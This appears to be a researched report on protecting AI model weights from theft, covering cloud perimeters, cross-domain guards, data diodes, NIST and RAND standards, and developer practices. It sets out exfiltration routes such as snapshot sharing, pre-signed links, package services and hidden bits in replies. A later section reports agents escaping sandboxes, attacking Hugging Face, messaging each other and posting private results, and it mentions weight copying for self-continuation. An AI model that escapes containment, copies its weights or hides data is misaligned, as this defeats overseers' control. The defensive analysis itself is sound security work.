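Google's version, VPC Service Controls, puts a perimeter around a group of projects (Google's basic unit for organising cloud resources) or a folder of them, according to Native, a cloud security company. Google Cloud says a client inside the perimeter with private access to the perimeter's resources can't reach unauthorized resources outside. The job's upload to the outside bucket should therefore fail with either set of credentials, as long as the job uses that private access. Google Cloud says the product is meant to stop both insiders and outside attackers.

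An administrator can allow exceptions to a perimeter through egress rules for outgoing requests and ingress rules for incoming ones. Google Cloud gives the example of letting clients with sensitive data read public datasets but not write to them. This has the same effect as the Bell–LaPadula ban on writing down, although the rule depends on where the client is, not on what it has read. A "bridge" between two perimeters is much broader because it opens access in both directions. An egress rule is safer than a bridge for a project that needs one file from the weights perimeter.

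Google also offers a dry-run mode, which logs the requests that a perimeter would block but lets them through. Native says this mode exists because enforcement unexpectedly breaks things. For example, the machines that Google's Cloud Build service uses to compile software are outside the perimeter by default. Like SELinux's permissive mode, dry-run mode wouldn't protect model A if the company left it on.

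Google Cloud says that the same perimeter can cover training jobs and model endpoints, but coverage is incomplete. Its *Supported products and limitations* refers to a list of operations that VPC Service Controls can't restrict. For at least one storage product, Google Cloud says the perimeter doesn't cover reads and writes over the file-sharing protocols NFS and SMB. A company that keeps checkpoints on shared file systems would need ordinary network rules to protect them.

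The nearest equivalent in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is the network security perimeter, which became generally available for storage accounts in September 2025 (TJ, 2025, *Protect your Storage accounts using network security perimeter*). It blocks public access to the storage accounts inside it unless an explicit rule allows the traffic, and Microsoft says the perimeter's rules override a storage account's own firewall settings. So an engineer could not expose the checkpoint to the internet just by setting its storage account to public.

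Azure's perimeter does less to stop the researcher's upload. Microsoft describes it as a boundary around managed services, such as storage and databases, that are outside the customer's virtual networks. A job on a virtual machine runs inside such a network, so the perimeter's outbound rules don't control where the job sends data. The company would have to add a firewall or Azure's service endpoint policies, which limit which storage accounts a virtual network can reach.

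The tests are also simpler than Amazon's. As of August 2025, inbound rules could accept traffic by IP address or subscription (roughly, an Azure account), and outbound rules could filter by domain name, according to Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters* (2025).

### Sharing a disk instead of copying a file

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's disk. If the checkpoint is on that disk, the snapshot contains the weights. AWS lets an authorized user share the snapshot with another account by changing one setting. The perimeter's test of the resource doesn't stop this. *Perimeter implementation* explains that the user is changing a snapshot that belongs to the company, so the ID matches, even though the new setting gives access to an outsider. Machine images, which contain a disk ready to start on a new server, have the same problem.

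The outside account can then copy the disk within AWS, so none of the terabyte would count toward a cap on the cluster's own connection. The company should let only a few privileged roles change these sharing settings. AWS provides a ready-made service control policy against sharing snapshots publicly. Encryption is a second barrier if the company uses its own key, because the outside account would also need permission to use the key, and a resource control policy can deny that permission.

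Several services can also send data to a destination in another account. For example, a user can set up a log service to forward everything it receives to an outside account. AWS suggests either restricting who may change the destination setting or running a program that detects and removes forbidden destinations. For model weights, restricting who may change the setting is much better, because removing a destination even a minute later can't recover data already sent.

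### Links, provider buckets and outside services

A pre-signed link is a web address that contains a signature made with somebody's credentials. Anyone who has the link can use it without an account until it expires. If the researcher made a link to the checkpoint and emailed it to an accomplice, AWS would treat the download as the researcher's request, so the rules on identities wouldn't stop it. The rules on expected networks would block the download if the accomplice was outside the company's network.

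AWS services also create such links themselves, including links to container image layers. These links can be a risk if someone has packed the weights into an image. Amazon's samples include a service control policy that stops users from requesting several kinds of link.

Companies also have to make exceptions for buckets that AWS owns, because their machines download updates and software from them. The sample endpoint policy for storage lists about 50 bucket names or patterns. It allows only reading and listing, so a job couldn't use this exception to upload the weights. An administrator who allowed every action on those buckets would be relying on AWS's settings to block uploads.

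Exceptions for business partners who need to receive files require more care. AWS recommends checking the partner's account number as well as the bucket's name. If the partner deletes the bucket, a stranger could create a new one with the same name, and a rule that checked only the name would allow copying to it.

Some services act for a user in ways that the rules on resources don't cover. Amazon's AppSync connects applications to data sources, and a developer can choose a program in an outside account as one of those sources. AppSync then calls that program under its own identity, which service control policies don't restrict. The samples suggest checking the setting before deployment or monitoring for changes to it. On accounts that hold weights, the company could also block every service that its jobs don't need.

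The policies also don't cover every AWS service. AWS (2024) introduced resource control policies for a small group of services, and AWS (2026) extended them to the DynamoDB database in February 2026. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* listed 44 supported entries that August, but several widely used services were still missing, including Lambda, which runs short programs, and Bedrock, which hosts AI models. The storage and encryption-key services are supported, so the company should keep model A's checkpoint and its keys there.

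Laptops are another weak point, though staff don't need to keep a terabyte checkpoint on one. An employee could download files at the office, join a public Wi-Fi network and upload them to a personal account. *Perimeter implementation* says that permanent VPN connections and monitoring software reduce this risk but don't remove it. Companies that can't accept the remaining risk usually give staff remote desktops, which keep the data on machines in a controlled network.

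### The organization's own administrators

Resource control policies don't affect resources in the management account, and Native's *AWS RCP vs SCP* says service control policies don't either. If the company kept model A's checkpoint in that account, neither kind of policy would protect it. The account should therefore contain no weights and run no research jobs.

People who administer the management account can change the rules for every other account. An attacker with their credentials could remove the perimeter, copy the checkpoint and put the perimeter back. The company should restrict these administrators in the same way as those on its own machines, and log their changes on a system they can't edit. It should also stop accounts from leaving the organization, because the organization's policies no longer apply to accounts that have left.

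There appears to be no public account of anyone stealing model weights past a data perimeter. This is only weak evidence that perimeters work, since few companies say whether they use one and victims often keep thefts quiet. The documented problems are mostly gaps in coverage and configuration mistakes. Mooney points out in *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations* that applying controls at several levels protects data better but makes it harder to know where the gaps are.

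The company can test for those gaps using a large file of random numbers instead of the checkpoint. Its security staff would try to move the file to a test account outside the organization by every route described here, and repeat the tests whenever someone adds an exception or a new cloud service.

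## Cross-domain guards and data diodes

A data perimeter checks which account would receive the data but not what the data contains. Agencies that keep a separate network for each classification level need finer control, because they want only certain messages to cross between networks. They use a cross-domain guard, a device or program that inspects each item and releases or blocks it. The more sensitive network is called the "high side" and the other the "low side". For model A, the high side could be the private cluster at (Weights, {A}), and the low side could be the company's Internal network, which includes the metrics dashboard.

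A guard takes the message out of the network packets it receives and sends a new one, whereas a firewall forwards the original packets, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation (Adam, 2024).

### One message through a guard

Suppose the researcher's job has tested model A on 1,000 questions and needs to report the result to the dashboard. The message might be:

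```
label=Internal  model=A  test=maths-2  correct=734  total=1000
```

A guard that followed the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) would handle it roughly like this:

1. The guard blocks all traffic by default. It receives this message because the job has proved that it is an approved sender.
2. It ends the job's network connection and extracts the message. This is a "protocol break", and it keeps anything hidden in the packet headers from reaching the low side.
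3. It compares the message with a schema, which lists the permitted fields and values. An extra field or a score of 1,200 out of 1,000 would fail.
4. A content filter looks for forbidden material and rewrites the message in a standard form. For example, it removes extra spaces, which could encode data.
5. It checks that the low side may hold data with the message's label. A message marked (Weights, {A}) would go no further.
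6. If the rules require it, a person reviews the message. A score wouldn't need this, but a written report might.
7. The guard opens a new connection on the low side and releases the rebuilt message.
8. It logs the message and the decision.

The label check mainly catches mistakes, because the job itself wrote the label and a malicious job could mark anything as Internal. The Directorate also warns that human reviewers can't reliably find hidden content without technical help.

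The Directorate also wants guards to monitor the volume of traffic and act when it passes a threshold, which is a form of outbound cap. If part of the guard fails, the guard should normally block all traffic until someone repairs it.

### Fixed formats and free text

The score in the example carries just under 10 bits, and a choice among 16 approved test names would add 4 more. A 500-token reply from model A could carry about 8,300 bits, and a schema can do little to reduce this because almost any sentence is valid.

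Free text and complicated files are also harder to filter. Gehani and Ciocarlie (2012), in *Composing Cross-Domain Solutions*, argue that developers need to verify filters formally, but that a single large filter becomes harder to verify as the content it checks grows more varied. An office document may contain images, fonts and other documents. For files like these, the Australian guidance recommends taking the file apart, discarding whatever doesn't fit the format's specification and building a clean copy. The filter has to repeat this for every embedded file.

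Even a clean copy can hide data. If a customer asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are both good answers, so a compromised server could send one bit by choosing between them, and there would be no reason for a filter to block either. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in valid data, so a guard that handles complex files can only reduce how much gets through. Searching for forbidden words won't stop a deliberate leak, and an encrypted piece of the checkpoint looks like random data. Running the model again to check replies can detect more, but only because the checker also has the weights, the prompt and the seed.

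The company can avoid some of this by changing what it sends. For instance, the researcher's job could export a table of numbers in a fixed format, and a program on the low side could draw the plot.

### Why hierarchical labels suit guards badly

Many guards have run on operating systems that enforce the Bell–LaPadula rules. *Security Anti-Pattern*, a blog post, argues that these rules suit guards poorly. Its example is a guard that passes files from a Secret network up to a Top Secret one. One process receives each file, a second scans it for viruses and a third delivers it. A developer might label the processes Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret, so that data moves upward from each to the next. But the rules also let the receiving process write directly to the delivering one, so a file can skip the scan.

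Extra categories can close that gap, but logging opens another. Every stage has to report to a logging and monitoring process and answer its queries, and the logs have to end up on the high side. The logging process therefore needs an exemption from the label rules, and a file could travel through it, bypassing the filters. When data goes from high to low, essentially all the processes need exemptions because the guard's purpose is to write data to a lower level. Between two allied countries, the labels don't help because neither network is higher than the other.

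SELinux's type enforcement can describe the path directly. Simplified rules for model A's guard might be:

```
allow receive_t raw_t:file append;
allow check_t   raw_t:file read;
allow check_t   clean_t:file append;
allow release_t clean_t:file read;
```

The receiving program can't write to the clean files, and the releasing program can't read the raw ones. If no other rule connects the two programs, every message has to pass through the checker. The post calls this an "assured pipeline" and suggests sending log records through the same filters as the data.

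The post's author belongs to a group that made an SELinux tool for designing guards, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the argument is still convincing. Flows in Denning's lattice are transitive, and a guard needs an intransitive one. Data must flow from receiver to checker and from checker to release, but never straight from receiver to release. Rushby had to extend noninterference for the same reason. The author admits that type enforcement can't make the checker correct.

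According to myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines*, the US standards agency NIST also calls for filters in a single line, enforced by both discretionary and mandatory access controls, because parallel filters make it easier for data to miss one.

### Raise the Bar

Raise the Bar is the NSA's programme for improving guards. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it covers every guard that protects US classified information or that manufacturers sell for export. Green Hills Software, a supplier, dates the first version to 2018. The NSA keeps its library of standards on restricted government networks, so much of the public detail comes from official presentations and companies that sell guards.

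Sources on cross-domain systems describe several additions to an ordinary filtering product. *How to Meet NCDSMO Requirements for Zero-Trust Hardware-enforced Security*, by Coleman, Walker and Campbell, says that hardware must separate the two networks. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* says that developers must build each transfer and filtering function independently, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. A related NIST control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, gives the example of two image filters that use different vendors' software libraries.

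Guards also have to pass tests in a government-approved laboratory. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. Adam says the NSA updates its requirements every year, but a product that has already passed can take a shorter "delta" assessment of what has changed. This should ease a problem Schaefer described with the Orange Book, under which products were often out of date by the time they passed.

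Adam estimates that a new guard still takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, and he recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible. Raise the Bar doesn't bind an AI company that handles no classified data, but the company could still buy a guard that has passed the tests and write its own rules for scores. There appear to be no public figures on how often such guards fail, so it's hard to say how much safer buying one would be than carefully designing its own.

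### How an optical data diode works

A guard depends on software, and a flaw could let data through in the wrong direction. A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands of glass, each with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. A diode has only one strand, with a light source on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side. Someone who took over the computers on both sides still couldn't send anything back along the fibre, because the receiving side has no light source.

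Most network software can't work over a one-way link. TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, starts with an exchange of messages between sender and receiver. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that isn't acknowledged.

Diodes therefore have a proxy, an intermediary computer, on each side. The sending proxy accepts the file over a normal TCP connection, acknowledges it, and then sends it across the fibre with a protocol that expects no reply, such as UDP. The receiving proxy rebuilds the file and opens a new connection to the destination. The acknowledgement tells the original sender only that the first proxy has the file, which could still be lost on the way to its destination.

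To compensate, the sending proxy adds redundant data. A simple method adds one extra packet, P, to every ten data packets:

> P = D₁ ⊕ D₂ ⊕ … ⊕ D₁₀

The operation ⊕ compares packets bit by bit and gives 1 where two bits differ. If any one packet is missing, combining the other ten with ⊕ restores it.

If a 1 TB file travels as a billion packets and the link loses one in a million at random, about 1,000 pieces of the file would be missing without the extra packets. With them, a group fails only if it loses two or more of its eleven packets, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the file is about half a percent. The extra packets add 10 percent to the data sent. Real losses often come in bursts, such as when the receiving proxy runs out of memory, so designers also limit the speed, spread each group out over time or use stronger codes. The receiving proxy can detect a damaged file with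 a checksum but can't request another copy, so either the sender repeats everything as a precaution or a member of staff phones to ask for a resend.

Commercial diodes commonly run at 1 or 10 gigabits per second. With the extra packets, sending a terabyte would take about 2.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 15 minutes at 10.

### Diodes around model A

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) calls for diodes on one-way connections between networks because they make it harder for an attacker to break in and take data out along the same path. A diode pointing into the cluster would suit training. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 60 TB, which would take about 15 hours to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. Code and software packages could enter the same way. A tampered package might still get in and damage the model, so the company would need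 filters on this path too, but the package couldn't send weights to its author through the diode.

However, scores have to come out, and a serving system has to return replies. A diode pointing outward stops attackers from sending commands in through that fibre, but it would still let model A's one-terabyte checkpoint out in 15 minutes. The guard and a cap on outbound volume have to prevent that.

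For traffic in both directions, the Directorate's guidance recommends two diodes, each with its own filter. Customers' prompts would enter through one, and replies would leave through the other. This keeps someone from using a flaw in the inward filter to send data out the same way. Together, though, the diodes restore a two-way connection, and they can't detect a reply that hides part of a weight.

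### Removable media and trusted administrators

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents. She was authorized to use SIPRNet, the Secret network, and copied files from it onto rewritable CDs. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA, gave journalists many highly classified files. He wrote in his memoir that he took them out on memory cards.

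Neither had to get the files past a guard, because the computers on the separate networks could write to media that a person could carry away. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes cross-domain security as a way of managing all of an organisation's data flows and says it is more than a single appliance between two networks.

Model A's checkpoint would have filled more than 1,400 of Manning's CDs, but it now fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and someone could copy it to a fast drive in well under an hour. That transfer would not count toward any cap on network traffic. The company should therefore disable the storage ports on every machine that can read the weights, lock up the servers and have researchers work through remote desktops.

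Administrators are harder to restrict, because they could turn the ports back on. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's director announced a rule that certain administrators' work would require two people. The Australian guidance applies the same idea to guards by recommending that different people run the firewalls, filters and audit logs, so that nobody can change the whole path alone.

### Permitted services as a way out

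OpenAI's models got past network restrictions in several incidents in 2026. In May, agents in training runs reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and others used a permitted web cache to create material on an outside site, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, models in cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, again mainly through the package service. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports a separate case in which an unreleased model that was supposed to keep its test results private got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub.

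OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one direct attempt to reach the internet in July. The package service was exempt from those controls because it had to fetch software from outside, so an agent that could misuse the service could also reach the internet through it. Many companies run a similar service, and a job that could read model A might use it to send out the model's weights.

An inward diode would remove this route if the package service had no other connection to the outside. Staff would choose packages on the low side, a guard would scan them, and the diode would carry them to a copy of the package library inside the cluster. Jobs should be able to read that library but not write to it, because OpenAI's agents also used the package service to leave messages for one another.

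Researchers would still need to request new packages. They could send a fixed-format message through the outward guard, choosing from a list of approved names and versions. With a million entries on the list, each request could carry at most 20 bits. The package might arrive the next morning instead of in a few seconds, and that delay would probably be researchers' main complaint about the design.

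## What weight-security standards require and developers report

A company that wants to know whether it protects its weights well enough can compare its controls with a published standard. Two detailed standards appeared in 2026, and both use terms from RAND's 2024 report. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote that report, explains that it estimated how feasible each of the 38 attack methods would be for different attackers. RAND then defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop:

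| Level | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

A dishonest researcher with permission to read model A therefore falls under SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later defined five matching levels for algorithmic insights, with a separate list of 44 attack methods.

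In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company could introduce them gradually over six to twelve months, though a company might already have many of them.

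RAND's summary of the framework doesn't name the 262 controls, and they might not stop the researcher's job from copying the weights. A more general RAND guide to AI security, for example, recommends that companies encrypt weights and limit access by role and privilege, but neither measure stops an authorized reader from making a copy. A company that adopts the SL3 framework should check whether its list includes the NIST controls that restrict where data goes after someone has read it.

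### The NIST controls that restrict copying

Five entries in the NIST catalogue are especially relevant. "AC" stands for access control and "SC" for system and communications protection. A number in brackets marks an addition to a basic control.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Example for model A |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(3), mandatory access control | Enforce a central policy under which a subject that has read information can't pass it to unauthorized subjects or objects, or change the labels or rules | The researcher's job can read the checkpoint but can't write it to the scratch directory |
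| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Enforce its own rules on where information may travel, within a system and between systems | The network refuses a transfer to the outside bucket |
| AC-16, security and privacy attributes | Attach labels to information and keep them attached in storage, in use and in transit | A backup of the checkpoint keeps the checkpoint's label |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Stop information from leaving without permission, and test whether it can | Staff try to smuggle out a large file of random numbers |
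| SC-31, covert channel analysis | Look for covert channels and estimate their maximum speed | Engineers measure how fast a job could send signals through shared storage |

AC-3(3) is close to the Bell–LaPadula model and also lets an organisation exempt trusted subjects. AC-16 would be hard to meet with SELinux alone, because SELinux labels are normally lost when a file is uploaded to an object store.

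NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in. In AC-4, the blank is the information-flow policy. One company could write that no job with access to model A may send data outside its cluster, while another could write only that outside web requests must go through a proxy. Both could meet AC-4, so an auditor has to read the policy as well as check that the company enforces it.

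A sixth control, CM-12, would help a company that has lost track of its copies. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the text in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. The control requires an organisation to record where it stores and processes certain information, who has access to the systems involved, and any change of location. For model A, that record would have to include every replica, backup and resumable training checkpoint.

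### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026 for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did former staff from Google, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

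The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised hardware. It is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

The outer part of the design, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites through encrypted connections, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and every job that needs direct access to them, including training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings.

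The researcher who studies model A couldn't open a notebook in the enclave, because the draft prohibits interactive coding there. He would have to write his code elsewhere and wait for staff to test and sign it, and the GPUs would run only code with a valid signature. At least two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, including one with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances.

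Signed code can still be harmful, because a signature proves only that somebody approved it. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data. They suggest having the hardware check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only GPU programs that somebody has verified both separately and in combination. They don't yet know whether either method is practical for training or for research on a model's internals.

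The rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 Network. AI models can write and run experiments there without a full human review, as long as the code runs in a confined environment with few privileges. This avoids delays, but the researcher's own work needs the weights, so he would still have to wait for a signature.

Special hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. The draft doesn't specify the cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and the company's view of the threat. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than anything that has to leave. To keep the cap low, a company could remove a model's hidden reasoning before releasing its answer, or combine results inside the enclave. It could also release only a high-level plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside carry it out.

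#### Training across several sites

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and a company can't connect two enclaves directly over a network. Any transfer too large for the cap must be made on encrypted drives. These rules would be a serious problem for a company that trains one model at several sites, because GPUs normally combine their gradients at every training step.

A full set of gradients for model A would take up about a terabyte at 16 bits, which fits on one drive, but the delay is a harder problem. If the sites exchanged drives once a day, each would train alone for hours, and their versions of the model would drift apart. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges for reinforcement learning as a speculative possibility, but say that training across sites may be infeasible. They also aren't sure whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance connection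 from a determined state, so they ask for evidence on that and for other ways to train.

#### Incoming data and outgoing weights

The draft includes AC-4 but uses it to screen incoming data. All outside data must wait in a separate staging area until automated checks clear it, and people review some or all of what the checks reject. The checks are meant to catch poisoned training data and hidden instructions that could sabotage a model or cause it to leak weights. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

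For outgoing weights, the draft relies on isolation and the cap, and does not include AC-3(3), AC-16 or SC-31. The omission is weak evidence that the task force considers these controls unnecessary, since the draft says SL5 needs many more controls, and a company can write a label policy much faster than it can construct a building. But an enclave is much like the private cluster at (Weights, {A}). If everyone and everything inside has the same label, comparing labels adds little, except where the company needs to keep models A and B apart.

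The draft does address one covert channel. It requires shielding for racks that process protected weights, because an advanced model might be able to send signals by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware.

It defers other defences against a misaligned model to later versions. US agencies have since published some guidance on that problem. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 16 October 2026 for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices include giving agents as few permissions as possible and sending their traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. The agencies also list copying weights among the ways an agent might keep itself running after staff try to stop it.

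Customers couldn't connect to the SL5 Network. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) asked whether a company could keep running its models at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes doing this in separate facilities built only to run trained models, with strict internal divisions, data diodes and formally verified protocols for communication between the divisions.

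### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic described the security measures in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, whose levels are numbered separately from RAND's. It reported more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for governments. Two people have to authorize access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. Anthropic had also begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold weights, though it called these limits "preliminary". In its longer report on ASL-3, Anthropic said it expected its first attempt to have faults.

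Anthropic's stated security target is therefore closest to SL3, which is meant to stop criminals, and well below SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop state attackers. Two of its measures, the bandwidth limits and the two-person rule, also appear in the SL5 draft. The announcement is good evidence of what Anthropic intended in 2025 but much weaker evidence of how well the bandwidth limits work now.

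OpenAI's most detailed recent statements are about containing its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

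If these barriers work, they would also stop the researcher's job from uploading model A to the outside bucket, but not from copying the checkpoint elsewhere in the cluster.

OpenAI had announced other changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company reduced the permissions that people and programs hold all the time and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Removing shared services makes sense because the agents had escaped mainly through a shared package service.

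Software also examines a model's internal activity at every token and refers anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for data theft among other things. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Model A's checkpoint could leave over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, so this monitoring can't replace a network block or a cap. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

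### What outsiders have found

Ding's prosecution produced a rare outside record of how a large AI developer's controls performed, though only for documents, not for weights.

Public evidence about OpenAI's security comes mostly from employees and security researchers. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring tests of its newest models. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep releases on schedule. Independent researchers also told the reporters they had found bugs that exposed employees' messages and would have let the researchers see internal code, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their warnings.

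In a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems.

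OpenAI disputed part of this account. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the main repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said that the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to it in August.

The sources were anonymous, and some of their complaints date from before ChatGPT's release in 2022. But outsiders have confirmed part of what they said. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

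In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

Neither firm reported that the hackers reached any weights. That is consistent with the companies' claims that they protect weights more strictly than code or messages, but it doesn't confirm them, because nobody has said whether the hackers looked for weights. The incidents are more worrying for algorithmic insights, which people write down in code and messages.

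In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave an outside estimate that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where a cap on the data centre's connection would not protect them. She works with these companies, but presented the estimate as her own, not as the result of an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced major changes since the talk.

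No public audit appears to have placed any developer at a particular security level. Even the SL5 draft would let a company's own chief security officer certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. The October government practices recommend independent auditors but are voluntary.

The most useful test an auditor could run is an exfiltration test, which NIST control SC-7(10) already calls for. If an outside team tried to copy out a test file using a researcher's permissions, the company could publish how much of the file got out and how long staff took to notice, without revealing the routes the team used.
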